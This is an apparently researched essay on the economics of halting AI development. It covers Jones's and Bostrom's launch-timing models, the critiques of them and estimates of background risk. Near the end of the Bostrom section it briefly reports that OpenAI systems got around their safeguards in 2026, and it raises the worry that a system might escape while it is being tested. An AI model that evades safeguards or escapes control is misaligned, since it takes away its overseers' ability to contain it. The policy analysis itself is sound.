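In the thirty-year example, the benefit of faster growth depends heavily on γ. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility of a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. That is 6 today, 6.45 after thirty years at 2% growth and 6.94 after thirty years at 10%. Consumption almost ten times as high therefore raises the utility of a year of life by only 8%, compared with 34% when γ is 1.

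Most economists who use this kind of model set γ above 1, and Jones finds the results for lower values unappealing. If γ is 1 or less, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. But values above 1 put a ceiling on utility, however rich people become. When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7. The economist Philip Trammell, cited by Houlden, objects that somebody with unlimited wealth today can live better than somebody with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because today's medicines and electronics did not exist then. If superintelligence invented many new things worth buying, the ceiling might rise, and Jones's model would understate the value of growth.

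His figures also describe an average American. Extra income matters much more to people in poor countries, so they would have reason to take bigger risks for it. A halt would hurt them most if the gains from AI reached them, which is far from certain. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

### Why longer lives change the answer

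In a second model, Jones lets AI reduce deaths as well as raise growth, and the planner chooses once whether to launch it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year and the death rate may fall by half, but the launch carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. With γ at 2, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9% if AI only raises growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate.

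The jump is so large because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discounting, this makes the future worth about a third more, even without faster growth. A 25% chance of losing everything cancels that gain, since three quarters of four thirds is one. Faster growth adds the remaining few percentage points.

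But Jones compares launching AI with never launching it, and most supporters of a halt want to launch it eventually. The table also applies his equations to a thirty-year delay, assuming that a launch after the delay would carry no risk. Each figure is the risk of extinction above which launching now is the worse option.

| γ | Growth only, now or never | Growth only, now or in 30 years | Growth and longer lives, now or never | Growth and longer lives, now or in 30 years |
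|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 16% | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 12.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, growth alone is a weak argument against a halt, because even a small risk of extinction outweighs thirty years of extra income. Most of the loss from waiting comes from deaths that AI might have prevented. Once those are included, somebody with γ at 2 should launch now if they put the risk of an early launch at 10%, but wait if they put it at 20%. If the later launch still carries a 2% risk, the 14% in the table rises only to 15%.

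Jones's most startling result depends even more on comparing AI with never having it. If the planner gives the distant future much more weight, and AI brings both infinite consumption and a halved death rate, she should accept a risk of about 91% with γ at 2. This is because lower mortality makes the population permanently larger, and the extra people count for a great deal when she barely discounts the future. But a safe launch in thirty years would also secure almost all of that future. Compared with that alternative, the highest acceptable risk is 14% under the same equations.

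Heavy discounting favours haste. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show that quick gains from growth can outweigh even certain extinction if it comes late enough and the planner discounts the future. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

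### Growth and safety work during a pause

In Jones's first model, the economy doesn't grow at all while the AI is off, and the AI never gets safer. Houlden adds economic growth without the AI and improvements in its safety, both of which matter for a halt.

If the economy can grow 2% without AI, the planner is less willing to take risks, since she can get richer without them. In one of Houlden's cases, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15, and in another she should no longer run it at all. The change is small if AI would bring 30% growth, because 2% is then a poor substitute.

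Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Whether the pause helps depends on γ, the discount rate and how much safer the AI becomes. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In many other cases, it slightly lowers that value because the benefits come later and the risk has hardly fallen.

For longer pauses, Houlden assumes that the annual risk falls by about 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. At the slower rate, it falls from 1% to 0.6% after 5 years and to 0.27% after 13. On the same assumption, it would fall to 0.05% after 30 years, so the last 17 years of a 30-year halt would improve safety much less than the first 13. However, Houlden's table of the best pause lengths is unreliable. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind it and said that, with the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile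 in two more cases.

A steady fall in risk is also an assumption. Houlden says a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research while it lasts. If the crucial discovery came only after 25 years of work, the early years of a halt would seem to achieve nothing and the late ones would matter most.

### What reducing the risk is worth

The high value of life makes medical progress attractive, and it also justifies paying a lot to avoid extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

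In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

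A halt could cost more than that fairly soon. If it held growth at 2% when AI would have brought 10%, income would be 15.8% lower after a little over two years. If AI would have brought only 3.5% growth, the same loss would take about twelve years. The two costs are not quite alike, since money spent on safety comes out of today's incomes, while a halt takes income from people who would have been richer and so would have missed it less. A halt might also remove far more than a third of a percentage point of risk, which would justify giving up much more income. But Jones assumes that AI development continues, so his argument supports a large safety budget at least as much as it supports stopping.

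### What existing AI would still provide

A halt would forgo only part of the growth economists expect from AI. Acemoglu's small estimate and Goldman Sachs's larger one describe gains from adopting AI over a decade, and companies could get much of that from systems they already have. If AI spreads as slowly as electrification did, existing models would still be raising productivity well into a halt. Aschenbrenner's 30% and the second version of Jones and Tonetti's model depend on much more capable machines, and a halt would give up most of those gains.

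Using old technology more widely has limits. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, about 87% of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened. A halt on AI would be much milder, since engineers could keep automating tasks with ordinary software, robots and existing models. But the estimate suggests that a country can't rely for decades on getting better at the same tasks, so a halt might slow growth below its usual 2%.

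Recent scientific results show how hard it is to tell which discoveries would be lost in a halt. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the episode is weak evidence that AI can make such discoveries by itself, though Claude may still have been useful to its users.

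OpenAI's results in mathematics are more impressive. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, though, because it needs no laboratory and computers can check the answers. In most sciences, researchers still have to wait for experiments, and Jones thinks people must still decide which hypotheses to test.

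Since that model already exists, a halt now would probably leave mathematicians free to use it, unless governments judged it too dangerous. But if governments had begun a halt in November 2025, when MIRI published its treaty, OpenAI would probably never have trained the model. A halt today would likewise delay discoveries that nobody can yet name. Most of them would presumably be made after it ended, and a theorem proved thirty years late is still true. The people who would lose most are those who would have liked to know the answer, or could have built on it, but die before anyone finds it.

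## How long people now alive should want to wait

A person who expects to die within a few decades might gain from an early launch even if it is dangerous, and lose from a long halt even if the halt makes the launch safer. Bostrom built a series of models to find the wait that would give people now alive the most years of life. He takes the person-affecting view in all of them, without claiming it is correct.

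Bostrom's paper partly responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He also rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, while humanity without superintelligence is not. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient who can put off surgery in the hope of finding a better surgeon but may die in the meantime. The best time for surgery depends on how quickly surgeons are improving, how dangerous the disease is and how good life would be afterwards.

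### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by reversing ageing. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

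In his more modest case, where superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

Like Jones, Bostrom here leaves out the option of launching later. Someone who could have a safe launch in ten years would be foolish to accept a 97% risk today, unless they were very likely to die before then. So Bostrom's second model lets people choose the launch date.

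### The timing formula

The model needs four numbers:

- *m*₀ is the hazard rate of death before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match 40 years of remaining life.
- *m*₁ is the hazard rate of death after a successful launch. It is 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A fall of 10% a year, from 50% to 45% to 40.5% and so on, gives an *r* of 0.105.

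If the launch happens after *t* years, a person alive today can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years they would then expect.

To find the best date, differentiate *E*(*t*) and set the result to zero. After dividing out the common factors, this gives

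*p*₀e^(−*rt*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The left side is the risk that remains at time *t*, so people should wait until the risk has fallen to the level on the right. Solving for *t* gives the best wait, *t*\*:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the formula, people now alive should want to launch when it reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. Waiting another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and launching would have saved roughly four in five of them. The two effects nearly cancel at that point, and afterward the deaths outweigh the gain in safety.

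| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 80% | 2% | 19.7 years | 54% |
| 99% | 2% | 30.3 years | 54% |

The first two waits match Bostrom's published table. He gives no results for a fall of 2% a year, but the formula also reproduces most of his results for 1% a year, such as 14.3 years for an initial risk of 80%. His table also gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% falling at the same rate, which seems to be a misprint, since his formula gives 31.4.

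### What a wait of decades requires

Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the best wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by half each year, after 3.9 years it is low enough to launch. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at once. Long waits are best only when safety progress is moderate and the initial risk is very high.

According to the formula, a ten-year wait is the best choice only if the initial risk is at least 51%, however fast safety progresses. The minimum is 80% for a twenty-year wait and 94% for a thirty-year wait. Someone who puts the initial risk at 10% should not wait at all unless safety work cuts it by about 20% a year.

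In this model, people should want to wait for decades only if they are about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares and also think that safety work is slow. In that case, the wait doesn't end in a safe launch. In the last two rows of the table, people launch when superintelligence is still more likely than not to kill everyone, because they are running out of time. MIRI's treaty would instead keep the halt in place until experts agreed that superintelligence was safe.

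Waiting too long can be worse than launching immediately. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching immediately gives people an expected 700 more years of life, waiting 9.4 years gives 910, and waiting thirty years gives 668. If the initial risk is 80% and falls by 2% a year, however, waiting thirty years gives 394, close to the best possible 411 and much better than the 280 from launching immediately.

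### A more realistic death rate

These results assume a death rate that is too high for people now alive. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is 0.76%, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. He gets the higher figure by assuming that someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years has the same chance of dying every year. But most people's chance of dying stays low for decades and becomes high late in life. Bostrom's rate implies that 53% of people now alive would die during a thirty-year halt.

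Bostrom does not test how much this matters, so the calculations below are new but use his formula. If the death rate is 0.76%, the best wait in the first case rises from 9.4 years to about 20.

But a constant 0.76% is too low, because people now alive will age. Babies born during the halt would keep the population's average age down, but the person-affecting view excludes them. The relevant death rate is the one today's people will face when the launch is due. Suppose again that yearly deaths rise steadily from 62 million to 90 million over thirty years, and that everyone who dies is already alive today. Then 28% of people now alive would die in those thirty years, and the yearly death rate among those still alive would double to about 1.5%. The last column of the table uses this rising rate, continued past year thirty where necessary.

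| Initial risk and yearly fall | Best wait at Bostrom's 2.5% | Best wait at a constant 0.76% | Best wait at a rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 80%, falling 2% | 20 years | 58 years | 32 years |
| 99%, falling 2% | 30 years | 69 years | 38 years |

With the rising rate, the lowest initial risk that can justify a twenty-year wait drops from 80% to 48%, and for thirty years it drops from 94% to 75%. Medical progress during the halt would lower these minimums further. Bostrom's model can therefore justify long halts at considerably lower levels of risk than his own numbers imply. A long halt still requires a high estimate of the risk, and most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey that MIRI cites put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%.

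### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom includes this by adding a discount rate, ρ. The formula becomes

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then makes a person's future less than twice as valuable, compared with 35 times as valuable without discounting. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

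Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to launch. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, even though the bet would leave their expected remaining years unchanged. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that implies people would want about a 60% chance of winning to take such a bet. The table shows Bostrom's results as he adds these changes one at a time.

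| Initial risk and yearly fall | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, falling 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
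| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

When safety improves by 10% a year, these changes make only a few years' difference. They matter much more at 1% a year, because the risk then stays high for a long time and a small change in how much risk people will accept moves the launch date a lot. The 75.8 years should not be taken literally, because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, which leaves 15% of people now alive to enjoy that launch, when in reality hardly anyone would live to see it.

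The promise of a better life can shorten the wait only so far. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify waiting 3.6 years, since people must survive the launch to enjoy it. Discounting the future normally makes people more willing to wait, because they care less about the extra centuries of life, but if life would become much better straight after the launch, discounting makes them want to launch sooner.

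The risk-aversion estimate presumably comes from people's attitudes to ordinary lifespans. Nobody knows whether they would be equally cautious about risking an ordinary life for a chance to live a thousand years. If they would be more cautious, they should wait longer than the table shows.

### Who should want to hurry

The best wait for the average person is too long for some people and too short for others. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch in about four months, while someone with a steady 1% chance should want to wait about 17 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so on these assumptions they have no reason to hurry until they get older.

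Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, therefore gives him another argument for an earlier launch. He adds that the lower average age in poor countries is not a reason for people there to wait longer, because their life expectancy is enough lower that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

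The argument weakens if we think a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life. The old would then gain little from superintelligence and the young could lose a great deal, so the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people's doubts about living past seventy mostly reflect the illness and loneliness of old age, which a successful launch might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

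Bostrom may be too quick to conclude that prioritarians should hurry. He judges who is worst off by how long people would live without superintelligence. But if a launch fails, the people who end up worst off are children, who have had only a few years of life. A prioritarian who cares about how people's lives turn out would give the children's deaths extra weight, and might well want to wait longer.

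People also care about their families. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

### A short pause at the end

In the models so far, a year of safety work reduces the risk by the same proportion whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks the most useful time is just after developers have built a system that they could launch, because they can then study the real thing and use it to help with the research. He divides the wait into phases:

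1. Before the system exists, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year.
2. For the first 0.3 years after developers build it, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
3. For the next year, it falls by 25%.
4. For five years after that, it falls by 5% or 10% a year.
5. From then on, it falls by 2% a year.

The first 1.3 years with the finished system cut the risk almost in half, and the next five years reduce it much less. If the system already exists and launching it today would carry a 50% risk, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years. If the risk is 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years, the longest in any of his main scenarios.

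Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could have the system sooner. In one scenario, it is twenty years away and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime, so the wait is rather like a twenty-year halt. If people could skip some or all of that wait, and the initial risk were 50%, they should build the system immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Even if the initial risk were 99%, they should launch it after about 11 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

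The rates of progress he chose largely determine the length of these pauses. The best pauses are often exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because that is when he assumes progress slows. He has sensible reasons for expecting quick progress at first, but no data on whether it would last one year or fifteen. Someone who thinks alignment needs a deep theoretical discovery could choose different rates and get a much longer pause.

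He also uses the 2.5% death rate here, which makes the pauses too short. To model a medical breakthrough, he reruns the scenarios with a death rate of 0.07% during the pause. The best pause when the system already exists then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a risk of 80%. The true death rate lies between 0.07% and 2.5%, so the best pause should lie between the two results for each risk level.

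The best pause is about 34 years for an initial risk of 80%, and 41 years for 95%, if ageing has been defeated and the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. People would still want to launch eventually if they expected superintelligence to make their lives much better. But if nearly finished AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate to 5%, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% would be only 2.6 years.

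In all these models, building and studying a superintelligence is safe, and catastrophe can happen only at launch. MIRI would not accept this, since a dangerous system might escape while its developers were still testing it. The worry is plausible, because OpenAI's systems got around their safeguards in 2026 although nobody had decided to release them. If there is a serious risk of escape during the final pause, hurrying to reach that pause looks much less attractive.

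In Bostrom's most elaborate model, people decide when to launch as they learn more, rather than fixing a date in advance. They don't know how dangerous the system is, but they can test it periodically, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk.

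The improvements are small because Bostrom's tests are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. But the general idea also applies to long halts. If a halt ends when researchers meet agreed safety conditions, rather than after a fixed twenty years, faster progress on safety can shorten it.

### Do existing people care only about their own lives?

Some of the strongest criticism of the paper came from readers of LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people now alive want more than extra years of good life for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. A model that counts only the length and quality of their lives leaves out these wishes, even though the people who have them exist now.

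Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He said the paper's moral view would be "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions, because under it human extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone now alive has a good life. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on very small chances of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he was treating the view as a possible part of a more plausible one, not as the whole truth about ethics, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also said that governments act more as if they aim to benefit their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on preventing climate change than on services for people today, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka accepted that governments don't care equally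 about future people, but said that this is far from being indifferent to extinction. He thought almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

Another reader doubted that people care very much about humanity's future. Birth rates are falling, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people who were asked about extinction in the simplest way did not consider it uniquely bad.

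Habryka is surely right that most people care about humanity's survival to some extent, but the best wait changes a lot only if they care about it a great deal. We can test this by adding a term for humanity's survival to Bostrom's formula for *E*(*t*). Without this term, the best wait was 9.4 years for a 50% risk falling by 10% a year. Assuming that humanity survives the wait itself, the best wait grows by only three months if each person values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and to 17 years if they value it as much as 1,400 more years.

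In this model, concern for the future does little to justify a long halt unless it is very strong. A concern that strong brings people close to the impersonal view, from which Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

### Would the model accept killing 97% of people?

Another objection arose from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. Like Jones's models, the launch-or-never model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Nearly everyone would find the certain outcome monstrous. Yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors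 to rebuild.

Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any lower risk, and it leaves out much that matters, including how fairly the years of life are shared. He also thought that deliberately killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results were the same. People who object to unequal outcomes may also find it worse for a few people to live for centuries while the rest die than for everyone to share the same fate.

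These are fair answers, but they imply that we can't decide whether to launch from life expectancy alone. The same difficulty applies at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people in the model launch when it reaches 19%, which the model treats as equivalent to killing about one person in five for certain. Adding risk aversion makes people more cautious with their own lives, but the model still doesn't address whether anyone may take that risk with other people's lives.

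Another assumption in the models is that a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which might justify accepting an even higher chance of misalignment. But survivors might also be permanently oppressed, which some of his critics consider worse than death, and that possibility is a reason to wait longer.

### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to launch anyway, on the grounds that they had misunderstood their own interests, when doing so could kill everyone.

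Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies, because Bostrom chose to publish that analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later.

Bostrom comes closest to replying in his exchange with Kulveit. Kulveit had objected that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in charge of the patient's decision. Bostrom said that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks and benefits could help. He expects the actual decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are far from ideal, so he thinks it is useful to work out which way to nudge them.

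That supports the usefulness of the calculations but leaves open who may authorise a launch. Häggström is also only guessing about what people would accept, and their answers might depend on their age and health, as Bostrom's models suggest they should. A majority vote would not fully settle the matter either way. If most people voted to launch, they would be risking the lives of those who voted against it, and if they chose a thirty-year halt, many of the old and sick who wanted an earlier launch would die before the halt ended.

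## Pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers during the wait

Bostrom's models measure how many years of life individuals would lose by waiting. A long halt would also leave humanity exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters that superintelligence might have prevented. On the impersonal view, this risk may matter more than all the deaths from ageing and disease, because a disaster that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing.

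### Background risk and transition risk

Each extra year without superintelligence adds another year's risk of nuclear war, whereas the risk from launching superintelligence comes only once. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called dangers that build up over time "state risks" and the danger of making a change a "step risk". The philosopher Toby Ord preferred the term "transition risk" for the second kind in *The Precipice* (2020).

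EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to illustrate how a background risk builds up. If nobody learns to deflect them, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. Background risk is therefore always a reason to hurry. Postponing the launch of advanced AI does not add to the risk of the transition itself in this way, and may reduce it if people use the time well, so transition risk may be a reason to wait.

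A transition can also introduce a lasting background risk. Every year since the invention of nuclear weapons has carried some chance of nuclear war. AI could introduce such a risk long before anyone builds a superintelligence, for instance if existing models make it easier to create a dangerous virus.

If the hazard rate is *h* and stays constant, the chance that the disaster happens within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

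| Hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |

Over thirty years, background risk adds up to about 3% if it is 0.1% a year, and to about 26% if it is 1% a year. Much of the disagreement about background risk is over which annual rate is closest to the truth.

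### How likely are these disasters?

Ord's book gives his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years:

| Danger | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
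| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |

Without AI, these risks add up to roughly 9% a century, or about 0.09% a year if the risk is evenly spread. The background risk over a thirty-year halt would then be about 2.7%. More than half of that comes from the two vaguest rows, and without them the risk is about 1.1%. The "other" dangers include nanotechnology, dystopian governments, aliens, and microbes brought back from other planets, and it is hard to say how a halt would affect most of them.

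Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the risk from superintelligence this century depends both on how likely people are to build it and on how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. If there were an even chance that somebody builds it, a total risk of 1 in 10 would mean a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe from a launch.

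Ord warned that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that range surprisingly confident, since people could reasonably be unsure how many zeros the numbers should have. A much harsher critic puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year, over a million times lower than Ord's estimate. That figure seems far too precise for an event nobody has observed, but Ord's estimate isn't based on much data either.

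The risk of extinction from natural causes is easier to estimate because humanity has survived them for so long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), put it below one in 870,000 a year, or less than one in 29,000 over thirty years. Almost all the background risk during a halt is therefore human-made.

These figures are for extinction and other permanent losses, which are much less likely than disasters that kill a great many people. A nuclear war could easily kill hundreds of millions. But Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that, with present arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation.

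The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people to forecast the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction. They included experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting near-term events. Participants debated each other and revised their forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

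Those totals include the risk from AI. The superforecasters' median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% from nuclear war, 1% from natural pandemics and 0.8% from engineered ones. Ord is far more worried about engineered pandemics. He thinks they are more likely to destroy humanity's potential than the superforecasters think they are to kill a tenth of humanity.

Forecasts of nuclear war don't agree well. In the 2024 survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%. At the same yearly rates, the chance over thirty years would be about 7% or 1.4%. But the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had given a 1.8% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, by 2050. Killing 800 million people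 can't be more likely than killing 10 million over the same period, and five extra years are not enough to explain the gap. The two groups may have included different people, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in forecasts of nuclear escalation. It attributes this mainly to deep disagreements about how escalation works, such as which paths to nuclear war are most likely and whether governments could control a conflict after the first use of a nuclear weapon. Adding more forecasters would not necessarily settle these disagreements.

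For people now alive, background risk is a small part of the harm of waiting. The tournament's 1.8% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 means at least about 15 million expected deaths, roughly as many people as now die every three months. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths a year, compared with the 62 million people who die each year anyway.

### The best time to launch if only survival matters

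In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model of the choice between background risk and transition risk. It assumes that humanity faces a constant hazard rate of extinction, *h*, until advanced AI is launched. The launch itself may cause extinction, but if it goes well, humanity is safe forever and achieves its full potential. The only goal in the model is to make that outcome as likely as possible, so cures and income that people miss while they wait carry no weight.

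Suppose the transition risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at rate *r*, as in Bostrom's formula. After *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the chance of a good outcome from launching then is

*V*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. To find the best date, differentiate *V*(*t*):

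*V*′(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × [*rp* − *h*(1 − *p*)].

Inside the brackets, *rp* is how quickly waiting reduces the transition risk. The other term, *h*(1 − *p*), is how quickly waiting loses good outcomes to background disasters. It includes the factor 1 − *p* because a disaster costs nothing extra in cases where the launch would have killed everyone anyway. Waiting helps as long as *rp* is larger. The two are equal when

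*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*),

so humanity should launch once the transition risk has fallen to that level. The best wait is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*) / *h*],

or zero if the risk is already low enough.

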